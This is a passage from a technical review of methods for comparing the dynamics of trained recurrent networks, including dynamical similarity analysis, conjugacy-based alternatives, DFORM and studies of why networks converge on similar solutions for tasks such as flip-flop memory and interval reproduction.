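where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. The matrix appears on both sides because an operator turns one state into another. To use A₂ in the other network's coordinates, one has to convert the state, apply A₂ and convert back. Ostrow and colleagues find C by gradient descent, which typically levels off after about 200 iterations but may not find the best alignment. They also use an angular version, which measures the angle between the aligned matrices.

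#### Two distances worked by hand

One operator might rotate the plane 10 degrees anticlockwise per step and another 20 degrees anticlockwise. Rotating the coordinates changes neither operator, and a reflection would make the 20-degree rotation clockwise, which is further from the 10-degree one. The distance is therefore √8 × sin 5°, or about 0.25, and the angular version is exactly 10 degrees. Two rotations of 10 degrees in opposite directions are at distance zero, because a reflection turns one into the other.

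The two rotations trace the same circle, so you couldn't tell them apart by shape alone. DSA separates them by speed. This sensitivity to speed could be useful or unhelpful for comparing clocks, because two loop networks that take 60 and 80 steps per cycle are the same solution type in the interval study but rotate at different speeds.

The second example compares A₁ = (0.9, 1; 0, 0.5) with A₂ = (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5). Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and a linear change of coordinates turns one into the other, but they are still about 0.85 apart. Rotations and reflections can't make them match because they preserve angles, and the eigenvectors are 22 degrees apart in A₁ and 90 degrees apart in A₂.

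This distance reflects a real difference in behaviour. A state that starts at (0, 1) grows to about 1.5 times its original length under A₁ before decaying, while under A₂ the state can only shrink. Whether to count this temporary growth as part of the dynamics depends on the purpose of the comparison. It could change how noise affects a network, but it disappears under the right choice of coordinates.

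The full method may not give 0.85 for this pair, because it rescales the data before fitting the operators. If the two data sets contain exactly corresponding states, their rescaled coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the distance is zero. The distance can be above zero if the systems visit different states, or if noise of equal strength in every direction disturbs both.

Rescaling also changes the measured distance between the rotations. Without rescaling, operators fitted to two successive values of a single cosine are (1.97, −1; 1, 0) when the cosine advances 10 degrees per step and (1.88, −1; 1, 0) when it advances 20. These operators are only 0.09 apart, but rescaling makes the distance 0.25 again. A DSA distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers prepared the data.

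#### How well it works on simulated systems

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems whose dynamics they already knew. In one test, they simulated three decision-making mechanisms: a system with two stable fixed points, one with a line of fixed points, and one with a single stable fixed point. They chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. Procrustes distance, which compares activity after aligning it with the best rotation or reflection, could not easily separate the three, but a simple classifier using DSA distances identified the mechanism almost perfectly.

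Noise pushed each system off its average trajectory, and the system's response revealed its dynamics. Artificial networks often have no noise, so trials that follow nearly the same path contain little information about the dynamics near that path. Adding small disturbances can supply this information.

In another test, Ostrow and colleagues distorted the activity of a network that has a ring of stable states. DSA's angular distance from the least distorted version stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance grew. When they cut the ring to make a line, the angular distance stayed near zero for different amounts of cutting and jumped almost to 90 degrees as the ring closed. So DSA can respond sharply to a qualitative change in the dynamics.

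Two networks can lie on opposite sides of a bifurcation and still have a small DSA distance between them. For example, a system that rotates by 10 degrees at each step circles forever, but if it also shrinks by 1% at each step, it spirals into a fixed point. The operators of these two systems lie only 0.014 apart, much less than the 0.25 between the 10-degree rotation and another rotation that also circles forever.

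Linear operators also can't exactly reproduce a network with several isolated fixed points, because an operator that leaves two points unchanged must leave every point on the line through them unchanged. When a network stores one bit at two isolated fixed points, the fit therefore has to rely on how the activity moves around those points.

### Topological conjugacy

Ostrow and colleagues describe DSA as measuring how far two systems are from being topologically conjugate. Let f be the rule that moves one system forward by a step, and g the rule for another. The systems are topologically conjugate if there is a continuous relabelling of states h, with a continuous inverse, such that

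h∘f = g∘h

In other words, taking a step in one system and then relabelling the state gives the same result as relabelling it and then taking a step in the other system. Conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points and of cycles of each length. The rotations of 10 and 20 degrees are not conjugate, because the first returns to its starting point after 36 steps and the second after 18.

Two systems can be conjugate and still differ in ways that matter for timing. The rules x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x are conjugate through the relabelling h(x) = x^6.58 for positive x and its mirror image for negative x. Under the first rule, activity takes about 6.6 steps to fall from 1 to 0.5. The relabelling matches 0.5 with about 0.01, which the second rule also reaches from 1 in about 6.6 steps. But conjugacy doesn't require the readouts to respond at matching states. If both readouts respond when activity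 falls to 0.5, the first responds after seven steps and the second after one.

A 20-unit network and a 50-unit network have phase spaces of different dimensions, so no continuous relabelling with a continuous inverse can match all the states of one with all the states of the other. Networks of different sizes can therefore be conjugate only on smaller sets of states, such as the loops or surfaces to which their activity settles.

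#### The critique of July 2026

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that DSA's search over rotations and reflections is the wrong test for conjugacy. A relabelling of states determines how measurements of one system translate into measurements of the other. If a matrix P describes this translation, and F and G are the Koopman matrices of the two systems, conjugacy implies

P F = G P

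DSA also searches for a matrix that aligns the two operators, but it allows any rotation or reflection, including ones that no relabelling of states could produce. Godara and colleagues show that such an alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

A match between two networks' dynamics under a rotation or reflection doesn't guarantee a match under a relabelling of states, because some rotations and reflections don't correspond to any relabelling. For example, in a space of two measurements, one constant and the other varying with the state, swapping the two is a reflection. No relabelling can make this swap, because a measurement that has the same value in every state keeps that value however the states are relabelled.

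Godara and colleagues also give a case in which comparing Koopman operators up to a generalised rotation gives the wrong answer, even when the operators are exact. One system shifts an endless sequence of zeros and ones by one place at each step, and another does the same with zeros, ones and twos. Their operators match perfectly after such a rotation, but the systems can't be conjugate because 8 two-symbol sequences return to themselves after three shifts, compared with 27 three-symbol sequences.

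An alignment by rotation or reflection is not necessary either, because a valid relabelling can stretch some regions of phase space and compress others. For example, h(x) = x + 0.1 sin(πx) stretches the interval from 0 to 1 by up to 31% near 0 and compresses it by up to 31% near 1. The resulting P is a rotation or reflection only if the relabelling preserves the weight given to each region, for instance by carrying the distribution of states in one data set exactly onto that in the other.

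#### Searching over relabellings

Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts with a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, a regression finds the matrix P_θ that best translates the measurements. The distance is the smallest value of

‖P_θ F − G P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

over the whole family. Since every P_θ comes from a relabelling, CSA can't use an alignment like the swap above.

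Godara and colleagues tested CSA and DSA on the logistic map, f(x) = kx(1 − x), at ten values of k from 2, where the state settles at a fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic. They made a conjugate twin of each system by relabelling each state x as x + θ sin(πx). A measure of conjugacy should give the same distance between two systems if one of them is replaced with its twin. As θ increased to 0.3, the correlation between the original distances and the distances to the twins stayed near 1 with CSA but fell below 0.5 with DSA.

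They then described the same logistic maps with two different sets of 25 measurements, one made of waves and the other of polynomials. Across the two descriptions, the distances correlated with the original ones at 0.98 for CSA and 0.67 for DSA.

The last test used delay embeddings, as DSA normally does, to compare a system that contracts steadily towards a point with conjugate versions of itself. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08, while the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the operator's rank, reached between 0.5 and 0.8.

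This last result may exaggerate the problem for DSA as Ostrow and colleagues designed it, because Godara and colleagues' version does not rescale the retained directions to equal variance. The original system is also linear, so its delays contain only two independent measurements, a constant and the state itself. The delays of its nonlinear twin contain more, so the two operators describe different sets of measurements. The result still supports the wider criticism, because Ostrow and colleagues' version also chooses its measurements separately for each system, but it doesn't show how large the error would be for two similar recurrent networks.

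CSA had an important advantage in all these tests because its family of candidate relabellings always contained the true one. For a network of 50 units, nobody knows the right family in advance. If the family is too narrow, conjugate networks will look different, but a very flexible family, such as a neural network that can be run in reverse, makes the search much harder. Godara and colleagues present CSA as a template rather than a finished tool, and note that it is not a metric in the formal sense.

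Given the critique, neither a small nor a large DSA distance proves whether two networks' dynamics are conjugate. DSA can still help group networks that researchers recorded and processed in the same way, but showing that the groups differ qualitatively requires other evidence.

### Aligning the directions of motion

Chen and colleagues' method, DFORM, trains a neural network to learn a smooth, reversible change of coordinates φ between the phase spaces of two systems of the same dimension. The systems move in continuous time, with velocities f(x) and g(y). The Jacobian of φ converts each velocity f(x) into the other system's coordinates, and training pushes the converted velocity towards the direction of g at the matching state φ(x). The loss at each state is proportional to 1 − cos α, where α is the angle between the two velocities. DFORM adds the losses for φ and its inverse so that the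 match works in both directions.

DFORM needs the equations of both systems but does not need to simulate trajectories or approximate the dynamics with a linear operator. It can also align a large network with a simple low-dimensional template. Chen and colleagues used this alignment to locate saddle points and limit cycles, including limit cycles in recurrent networks trained on human brain scans.

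By default, DFORM ignores speed. It matches two loops with different periods perfectly, just as the interval study treats them as one type. But it also matches a path that the state follows at a steady speed with one on which the state slows down where a fixed point has vanished. Koch and Nandan's software can detect that difference. Chen and colleagues say that users can have DFORM take speed into account.

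The table compares four pairs of simple systems, with each discrete step taken as a snapshot of continuous motion. Conjugacy here refers to the individual steps.

| Pair | DSA distance between operators | Distance between eigenvalues | Same paths after a smooth relabelling, ignoring speed | Topologically conjugate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations of 10 and 20 degrees | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
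| Rotation of 10 degrees, with and without 1% shrinkage | 0.014 | 0.014 | No | No |
| (0.9, 1; 0, 0.5) and (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |

The loop and the spiral have the smallest positive distance between eigenvalues of any pair, yet they are the only pair whose paths can't match. Researchers need one measure to tell whether a network will keep circling and another to tell how fast it circles.

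### Inputs, time scales and geometry

The original DSA does not separate a network's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs, so two similar networks can look different if they receive different inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) address this in *InputDSA* by fitting one matrix for the internal dynamics and another for the effect of the inputs. They tested the method on four simulated systems that combined two kinds of internal dynamics with two kinds of input effect, with only 2 of the 20 dimensions visible. DSA scored 0.6 for grouping the systems by internal dynamics and InputDSA 0.94, where 1 means perfectly separate groups.

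Inputs are important in the interval task because the loop and shared-path networks differ in where Set moves the state. Fitting DSA only to the silent stretches leaves out this difference. InputDSA includes the pulse but represents it as the same push whatever the current state. Set has to reverse the order of the states, which such a push can't do. Fitting a separate operator to the steps during the pulse might work better.

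Other variants address the choice of time scale. *KoopSTD* (2025) separates fast and slow motion before comparing systems, because earlier measures based on the Koopman operator can perform poorly when a system has several time scales. This may matter for the interval task, which combines short pulses with much longer intervals. The recording rate can also affect DSA. A rotation of 10 degrees per step, recorded at every second step, has the same operator as a rotation of 20 degrees per step recorded at every step. In *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems*, Germain, Flamary and colleagues (2026) propose a distance that does not depend on the recording rate. It uses both the operator's eigenvalues and the directions in which they act, so it includes some geometry that eigenvalues alone leave out.

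Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, combine geometry and dynamics in another way, called metric similarity analysis. Suppose trials differ in two quantities, such as interval length and time since Set. Each network maps this two-dimensional range of conditions onto a surface in its phase space. The method compares how the networks stretch small regions of that surface and ignores how the surface bends through the surrounding space, so the distance between a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up is zero.

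At each point, the distance is 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest ratios between the two networks' squared stretching. If one network stretches both directions equally and the other stretches one direction three times as much as the other, the distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If only one quantity varies, there is a single ratio and the distance is always zero, so this measure can't compare two paths that depend only on elapsed time. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that conjugacy need not preserve geometry, so their measure can find differences between conjugate systems.

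Comparing every pair becomes slow with hundreds of networks. The 400 networks of the interval study form 79,800 pairs. Ostrow and colleagues report that one comparison takes between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor, so comparing all the pairs in sequence would take about four weeks even at 30 seconds each. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, introduce three faster ways of finding the best alignment. They also choose the operator's rank automatically by discarding directions that are likely to be noise. In a test with a three-dimensional system spread over 128 channels, this rank selection found the correct rank of 3 under moderate noise.

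### Deciding whether a distance is large

Distances from different papers are not directly comparable, because the measure can be defined or scaled differently. The two rotations are 0.25 apart, but the angular version of the distance gives 0.17 radians. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) divides the distance by the sum of the two operators' norms, which would give 0.09.

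A better reference is the distance between a network and itself. This can be estimated by running one network on many trials, splitting the trials at random into two halves, fitting an operator to each half and computing the distance between the two operators. Repeating this with different splits gives a null distribution, the range of distances that can arise without any difference between the networks. Applying a random rotation to one half's coordinates also tests the search for the best alignment, because the rotation should change the distance only if that search fails.

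A distance above this range suggests a real difference, but not necessarily a qualitative one. The distance between two limit cycles with slightly different periods could easily exceed it if the data contain little noise. It therefore helps to include pairs whose relation is already known, such as two loop networks, or a loop network and a shared-path network. If the threshold excludes the top 5% of null distances, nearly 4,000 of the 79,800 pairs would exceed it by chance even if all the networks had the same dynamics.

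The number of delays, the rank and the preparation of the data should be the same for every pair of networks. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays and a rank of 100 in one experiment, but 10 delays and a rank of 1,000 in another. Different settings can be reasonable for different systems, but changing them within a set of networks could create differences between groups. Behrad and colleagues' automatic method uses the larger of the two ranks estimated for each pair, which can vary between pairs, so a large study would need to choose one rank for all of them. Researchers can choose the settings before looking at the distances, based on how well the fitted operators predict new trials, and then repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings.

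The interval task limits the number of delays. With an interval of 30 steps, the silent stretch before Set lasts 25 steps, so a list of 75 successive states would also contain pulses. Longer runs without input would avoid this, but they include behaviour that training did not constrain, so a comparison based on them would measure how the networks extrapolate as well as how they perform the task.

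Using both CKA and DSA can help explain how two networks differ. If CKA is low but the DSA distance is small, the networks' activity may follow similar rules but have different shapes. If CKA is high and the DSA distance is large, the networks may follow similar average paths but respond differently to disturbances. Ostrow and colleagues recommend using DSA alongside measures of shape when comparing models with brain recordings. With artificial networks, one can also check the interpretation directly by disturbing the state, or by withholding Set and letting the network run.

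## Why networks agree on some tasks

On some tasks, networks that differ in much more than their random seed still learn the same kind of dynamics. The best-known evidence is in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, in which Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared thousands of trained networks in 2019. Turner and colleagues call their own results "superficially opposite" to it. The studies' different tasks may explain part of this contrast, but later experiments suggest that much of the agreement among networks comes from training rather than from the tasks.

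### Thousands of networks on three tasks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the architecture (a vanilla network or one of three gated types), the activation function (tanh or ReLU), the number of units (64, 128 or 256) and the strength of a penalty on large weights (four levels). This gave 96 configurations. After finding good training settings for each one, they trained it from 30 different seeds, which made 2,880 networks for each of three tasks:

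- In flip-flop memory, the three-bit task of Sussillo and Barak, each of three outputs has to show the last pulse, 1 or −1, that arrived on its own input.
- In sine-wave generation, a constant input sets the frequency of a sine wave that the network has to produce.
- In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue that selects one of them. At every step, it has to output the running total of the selected signal and ignore the other.

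The shape of the activity varied with network design. On all three tasks, SVCCA scores grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA produced similar groups. The activation function sometimes affected the score more than training did. On the integration task, for example, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks.

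The fixed points varied much less. To compare them, the team built a fixed-point graph for each flip-flop network. They started the network 100 times near each fixed point and used the share of runs that ended at a given point as the weight of the edge to it. A stable fixed point has an edge only to itself, while a saddle point has edges to several others. They then put the fixed points in a standard order, based on the network's output at each one, and measured the distance between the networks' tables of edge weights.

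Three separate copies of the single unit with a weight of 2 give an example of such a graph. Each copy has stable points near 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at zero, so the three together have 27 fixed points. Eight are stable and form the corners of a cube, one for each combination of bits. Twelve lie on the edges of the cube, with one bit at zero, and about half the runs from each of these end at each of the two neighbouring corners. Six more lie on the faces and one at the centre. The trained networks had the same basic structure, with eight stable fixed points and saddle points with one, two or three unstable directions. Their graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

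In the sine-wave task, the networks had a single fixed point for each frequency, in the middle of the loop that the state followed. This point was slightly unstable, and nearby states spiralled outwards at roughly the required frequency. The LSTM with ReLU did not train well enough to include.

In the integration task, all the architectures formed approximate line attractors. A line attractor is a line of fixed or slow points, and the state's position along it can represent a running total. Vanilla networks kept the total in one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, so anything the input added in that direction stayed there. Gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions. The arrangement of points along the line also differed between tanh and ReLU networks.

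The graph method may also make the networks look more alike than they are. It can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the team kept only those with the most common number. The discarded networks made up less than 10% of the population, but they probably included any that stored the bits in a completely different way. In the interval study, only 7% of the networks fell outside the four common types.

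### Does the output leave room for variety?

One reason Turner and colleagues suggest for finding more variety is that they tested their networks on unfamiliar inputs, which can reveal differences that never appear in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loop network and the shared-path network also follow visibly different paths on the trained trials.

The other reason is the choice of tasks. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the 2019 tasks left networks less freedom because those tasks require an informative output at every step. The output always shows all three bits in flip-flop memory and the total in integration. In interval reproduction, the loss also covers every step, but the required output is zero for 195 of the 200 steps, so it gives no information about the elapsed time during those steps.

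For example, suppose the interval task also required the output to rise steadily from Ready until Set. A network whose state only moved around a perfect circle could not do this, because any weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates is a sine wave, which rises for at most half a circuit. An interval of 50 steps on a 60-step loop covers five-sixths of a circuit. The state would also have to move steadily in another direction, so a simple loop would no longer be a solution.

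Most of the tasks in the two studies fit the conjecture, but another memory task, MemoryPro, is an exception:

| Task | When the output is informative | What trained networks learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory | Every step | Eight stable fixed points |
| Sine-wave generation | Every step | One fixed point inside each loop |
| Context-dependent integration | Every step | Line attractors |
| Interval reproduction | At the response | Four common types |
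| Interval discrimination | At the response | Four common types |
| Delayed discrimination | At the response | At least twelve types |
| MemoryPro | During the response period | Typically a ring of fixed points |

In MemoryPro, a network receives a point on a circle as input, holds it in memory without responding, and then has to reproduce it. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, trained 500 networks on this task, with starting weights that ranged from zero to large enough to make the activity chaotic. The networks typically stored the point on a ring of fixed points, whatever the size of the starting weights. During the memory period the output is the same for every point, so under the conjecture one might have expected more variety. It may matter that the network has to output the point throughout the response period, whereas the interval task requires only a brief pulse.

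The tasks in the table differ in many ways besides their required output, and Turner and colleagues did not test the conjecture by changing only the required output of a single task. Difficulty also matters. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks make networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike.

### The same line attractor in different degrees

Turner and colleagues also trained vanilla networks of 25, 30 and 35 units on the integration task, following the 2019 procedure. All the networks formed an approximate line attractor, confirming the earlier result. The researchers then measured how the networks differed around the attractor, including how many directions the activity spread into after a few noisy inputs, how closely the input weights lined up with the attractor, and how well an input from three steps earlier could be decoded from the current state.

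They also measured the second-largest eigenvalue, which shows how quickly activity away from the line dies out. After three steps, an eighth of the activity in that direction remains if the eigenvalue is 0.5, and nearly three-quarters remains if it is 0.9. Two such networks could keep the same total on the same kind of line, but the one with the eigenvalue of 0.9 would retain much more about recent inputs.

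To compare behaviour, Turner and colleagues gave the networks five specially designed inputs, each adding up to zero, so the correct final output was always zero. The networks' errors on these inputs varied considerably, even among networks with very low training errors. These errors were only weakly related to the measurements of activity, which were only weakly related to one another. Turner and colleagues describe the variation as quantitative rather than qualitative. By the standard of the interval study, all these networks would probably count as one solution type, but they could still respond quite differently to an unfamiliar input.

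Some of this variation depended on how long the networks had trained. During extensive training, the training error fell in sudden steps, and with each step the networks' errors on the five unfamiliar inputs became more alike. Comparing networks after stopping training early could therefore overstate their differences. Even after extensive training, however, errors on the unfamiliar inputs varied much more than the training errors did.

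### How training can produce agreement

A task might have many solutions even if training nearly always finds the same one. *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (Turner and Barak, 2023) introduced the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency of recurrent networks to share attractors and reuse dynamics. Turner and Barak trained networks on pairs of tasks, and each task had its own input and output channels. In one version, only the current task's output counted towards the loss. In the other, the unused task's output also had to stay at zero.

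With the looser loss, the networks used the same region of phase space for both tasks, and a linear classifier nearly always failed to distinguish the two tasks' states. With the stricter loss, each task had its own attractor. Networks with separate attractors also satisfy the looser loss, so Turner and Barak continued training them with that loss and added noise. The attractors stayed separate. The looser version of the task therefore has at least two kinds of solution, but training from random weights favours the one in which both tasks share a region.

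Turner and Barak traced this preference to the order in which attractors appear. At first, zero is the only stable state, so activity from either task decays to zero. Training strengthens the recurrent weights until an eigenvalue passes 1 and two stable fixed points appear. Inputs from both tasks now drive activity to these points. If these points are enough to perform both tasks, the error falls, and little remains to drive the formation of more. Turner and Barak observed this in networks restricted to two-dimensional dynamics. When both tasks ran in the same trial and the network had to store two bits at once, a second eigenvalue later passed 1, and the network formed four stable fixed points.

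Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out a similar process mathematically. Their linear network has to add up its input while gradually forgetting it, so each contribution should fade as e^(−c\*t), where c\* is the required rate of forgetting. If the starting weights are small, the input and readout weights first turn towards the average of their two starting directions. The recurrent weights then grow along that same direction. From this point on, two numbers describe the learning: u, the size of the input and readout weights, and c, the rate at which the network forgets. The loss is

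L = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c\*) + 1/(2c\*)

It is zero when u = 1 and c = c\*. With c\* = 0.2, one eigenvalue of the recurrent weights rises to 0.8 while the others stay small, and a contribution fades by half in about 3.5 units of time, compared with 0.7 without recurrent weights.

Networks can have different weights but the same dynamics. The random seed determines the direction along which the weights grow, so this direction differs between networks, but each network ends up with a single slow direction and the same rate of forgetting. When the starting weights are large, training can instead fit the target while leaving the recurrent dynamics almost unchanged, so this reason for agreement no longer applies.

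Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. Hazelden and colleagues call their convergence on simple, low-dimensional dynamics "dynamic collapse", and trace it to how gradient descent changes a network's activity. They write the effect of one training step as

change in activity = −P K P\*(error)

The operator P\* carries the error back through time to compute how earlier activity should have differed. K converts this into a weight change, and then into the effect of that change on the state's motion at every moment of every trial. P carries the effect forward to later states.

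K limits how a training step can change the network's motion. The same weights act at every moment, so a correction made for one moment also affects others, in proportion to how similar the activity and inputs are at the two moments. If the activity has only a few dimensions, a training step can change the motion in only a few independent patterns over time and across trials. For the MemoryPro networks with the largest starting weights, K had only about seven effective dimensions, while P consistently had far more. Networks that started with larger weights had higher-dimensional activity even after training, but they still typically formed a ring.

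Hazelden and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the structure of the network and not only from the task. Their analysis gives good reason to expect low-dimensional dynamics, but it doesn't explain why training produces one low-dimensional solution rather than another. A limit cycle needs only two dimensions, and a single path that leads to a response can also fit in two. The same bottleneck could therefore lead networks to agree on MemoryPro but learn several types of solution on interval reproduction.

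### Penalising similarity to a trained network

If training causes the agreement, a different training objective should lead to other solutions. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) tested this on context-dependent integration, flip-flop memory and MemoryPro. For each task, Qian and Pehlevan first trained 40 ordinary tanh networks of 128 units, using ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All of them learned the usual solution. On the integration task, for example, every network had one line attractor for each context, and linear regression could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

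Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one, the reference:

loss = task error + 0.05 × S

S is the share of the variance in the reference network's activity that a linear regression on the new network's activity can explain. It is calculated after removing the part of each network's activity that the readout uses, since both networks need that part to produce the same output. A second new network was trained with a penalty for resembling either the reference or the first new network.

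Qian and Pehlevan's penalty depends on how much of the reference network's variance the new network's activity explains. Suppose a new network contained an exact copy of the reference's activity, with a variance of 1, plus unrelated activity with a variance of 99. The copy would explain all of the reference's variance, so the penalty would stay at its maximum. In the opposite direction, the reference could explain only 1% of the new network's variance, so a penalty based on that figure would be close to zero even though the network still used the old solution. A penalty based on CKA would have the same flaw.

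The penalised networks learned the tasks without storing information at stable fixed points:

| Task | Ordinary networks | Penalised networks | Best result in unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | One line attractor per context | Oscillations, with unstable fixed points that do not directly store the total | Second network moderately better with strong noise |
| Flip-flop memory | Eight stable fixed points | No stable fixed points at the output states | Second network moderately better with strong noise |
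| MemoryPro | Ring of fixed points | Activity that rotates during the memory period | First network much better with strong noise and a long memory period |

In the first penalised MemoryPro network, the activity for different angles rotates together and stays in the same order, so the network can recover the angle even though the activity keeps changing. In the first penalised integration network, the two contexts are easier to tell apart by the trajectory's shape than by its location. DSA distances between penalised and ordinary networks were also much larger than those among ordinary networks.

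These alternatives usually performed worse than ordinary networks in the training conditions. The penalised flip-flop networks made slight but noticeable errors in their output, and the first penalised MemoryPro network did much worse than ordinary networks when the memory period was short. The second learned the task poorly and never did better than the ordinary networks. With only two penalised networks per task, it is unclear how reliably the method finds useful alternatives.

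The experiment therefore shows that the tasks do not require fixed-point memory, at least if one accepts a slightly higher error. Under a stopping rule as strict as the interval study's, some of the alternatives might not count as solutions. But Huang, Ostrow and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for flip-flop memory by walking through weight space, and their altered network was still more than 99.9% accurate. Both results also count against a strong version of the conjecture about informative outputs. Requiring such an output at every step may make networks more likely to agree, but it does not force them to use fixed points.

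Even networks with line attractors can use different solutions. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, developed a theory of how the dynamics around a line attractor can change between two contexts. They found that equally accurate animals used different solutions, and they engineered networks that covered the whole range. Qian and Pehlevan note that a large population of networks trained in the usual way had reached only one corner of the range compatible with neural data.

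Qian and Pehlevan did not apply their penalty to timing tasks, where ordinary networks already vary. Applying it there could show whether it turns a loop network into a shared-path network or produces something that none of the 400 networks learned.

### Small weights or low activity

In their later paper on the linear memory task, Qian and Pehlevan analyse more precisely what favours steady memory. The network must reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay τ. They compare its solutions by the sum of the squared weights and the total squared activity over time.

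If only the weights matter, the best solution uses one direction of phase space. The input, readout and recurrent weights all line up with it, and the activity feeds back just strongly enough to offset the leak. For delays of at least one unit of time, the best eigenvalue is just below 1, so the activity persists almost unchanged.

If only activity is penalized, persistence is wasteful because the network stays active throughout the delay. A chain of directions needs less total activity, because each step can be stronger than the last and the activity surges only when the output is due. With 100 neurons and a delay of 10, a well-designed chain has a total activity of about 0.31, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.1. However, it requires a large set of recurrent weights. When both activity and weights are penalized, the best chain has an intermediate length. In a simplified calculation,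 this length doubles if the penalty on weights becomes 16 times smaller.

Gradient descent from small starting weights leads towards the single direction. Let τ be the delay, w the strength of the feedback along this direction, and b the size of the input weights and also of the readout weights. During training, w and b grow together so that w = τb²/2, and the network solves the task when b²e^((w−1)τ) = 1. For a delay of 1, training stops at w = 0.69, so the memory fades a little and stronger input and readout weights make up for it. For a delay of 4, it stops at w = 1.14, so the activity grows by three-quarters during the delay and keeps growing afterwards. To get stable memory at delays longer than 2, Qian and Pehlevan had to cap w at 1. In a tanh network, the tanh function would eventually stop the activity from growing.

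This preference may have contributed to the agreement in the 2019 comparison. All 96 configurations used gradient descent and a penalty on large weights, though its strength varied by a factor of 1,000. Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed that the fixed points hardly depend on the architecture, but they did not compare networks trained with and without the penalty.

#### Why low activity makes a network sensitive to noise

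Transient solutions also have a disadvantage that has nothing to do with the size of the weights. Let A = W − I, so that the activity t units of time after a pulse of size 1 is x(t) = e^(At)b, where b is again the full list of input weights. The effect on the final output of a small push to the state at time t is given by q(t) = e^(Aᵀ(τ−t))c, where c stands for the readout weights. Multiplying the two gives

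q(t)·x(t) = cᵀ e^(A(τ−t)) e^(At) b = cᵀ e^(Aτ) b = 1

The time t cancels out, and the last step is the condition for solving the task, so the product is 1 throughout the delay. If the activity is small at some moment, the output must be very sensitive to the state at that moment.

Adding up this product over the delay gives τ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the integral of a product can't exceed the square root of the product of the two squared integrals:

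τ = ∫ q(t)·x(t) dt ≤ √(∫ ‖q(t)‖² dt × ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt)

Let E_x be the total squared activity, and E_q the total squared sensitivity of an output to pushes at all earlier times. They include everything in the two integrals, plus any activity after the delay and any sensitivity to pushes more than τ before the output. Squaring both sides therefore gives

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

Random noise disturbs the state at every moment, and the variance it causes in the output is proportional to E_q, the squared sensitivity added up over the delay. For a delay of 10, a network that holds its activity at a size of 1 along the readout direction has a total of 10 for both activity and sensitivity, counting only the delay. Any linear network that reduces the activity total to 1 must have a sensitivity total of at least 100, so the same noise causes at least ten times as much variance in its output.

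The exact bound does not apply to nonlinear networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off when they trained tanh networks to remember whether a pulse was positive or negative. When the penalty on weights dominated, the networks stored the answer at two stable fixed points. Once the penalty on activity was high enough, the stable fixed points disappeared and the networks used precisely timed transients instead. These networks were more sensitive to noise.

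They also compared such networks with recordings from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a cue before responding. They trained each network to reproduce a single signal derived from the recordings, up to just after the cue to respond, and then tested whether it could predict the rest. Networks predicted poorly when the penalty on activity dominated, because their output died away too quickly, and when the penalty on weights dominated, because their output did not decay at all. Networks between these extremes that were trained with noise matched the recordings best. If brain circuits are under similar pressure to limit their activity, agreement among ordinary trained networks on fixed-point memory is only weak evidence that brains use it too.

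## How task difficulty, size and training settings change the spread

In their study of solution degeneracy, Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 networks under 68 conditions, with 50 random seeds for each, and measured how much the resulting networks differed. They varied one factor at a time: task difficulty, the strength of feature learning (how far training reshapes a network's internal activity), the number of units, or penalties on the recurrent weights.

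| Change | Dynamics | Behaviour outside training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More units, with feature learning held constant | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

### Fifty networks per condition

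The four tasks are flip-flop memory, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination and path integration. In path integration, a network receives the speed and direction of a movement at each step and has to keep track of the position. The standard network was a vanilla tanh network with 128 units. Training continued until the loss reached a threshold set for each task, between 0.001 and 0.05, and then for three more epochs.

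Huang and colleagues measured the variation among the 50 networks of a condition in three ways:

- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or, in delayed discrimination, the delay) and took the standard deviation of the networks' losses.
- For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs of networks.
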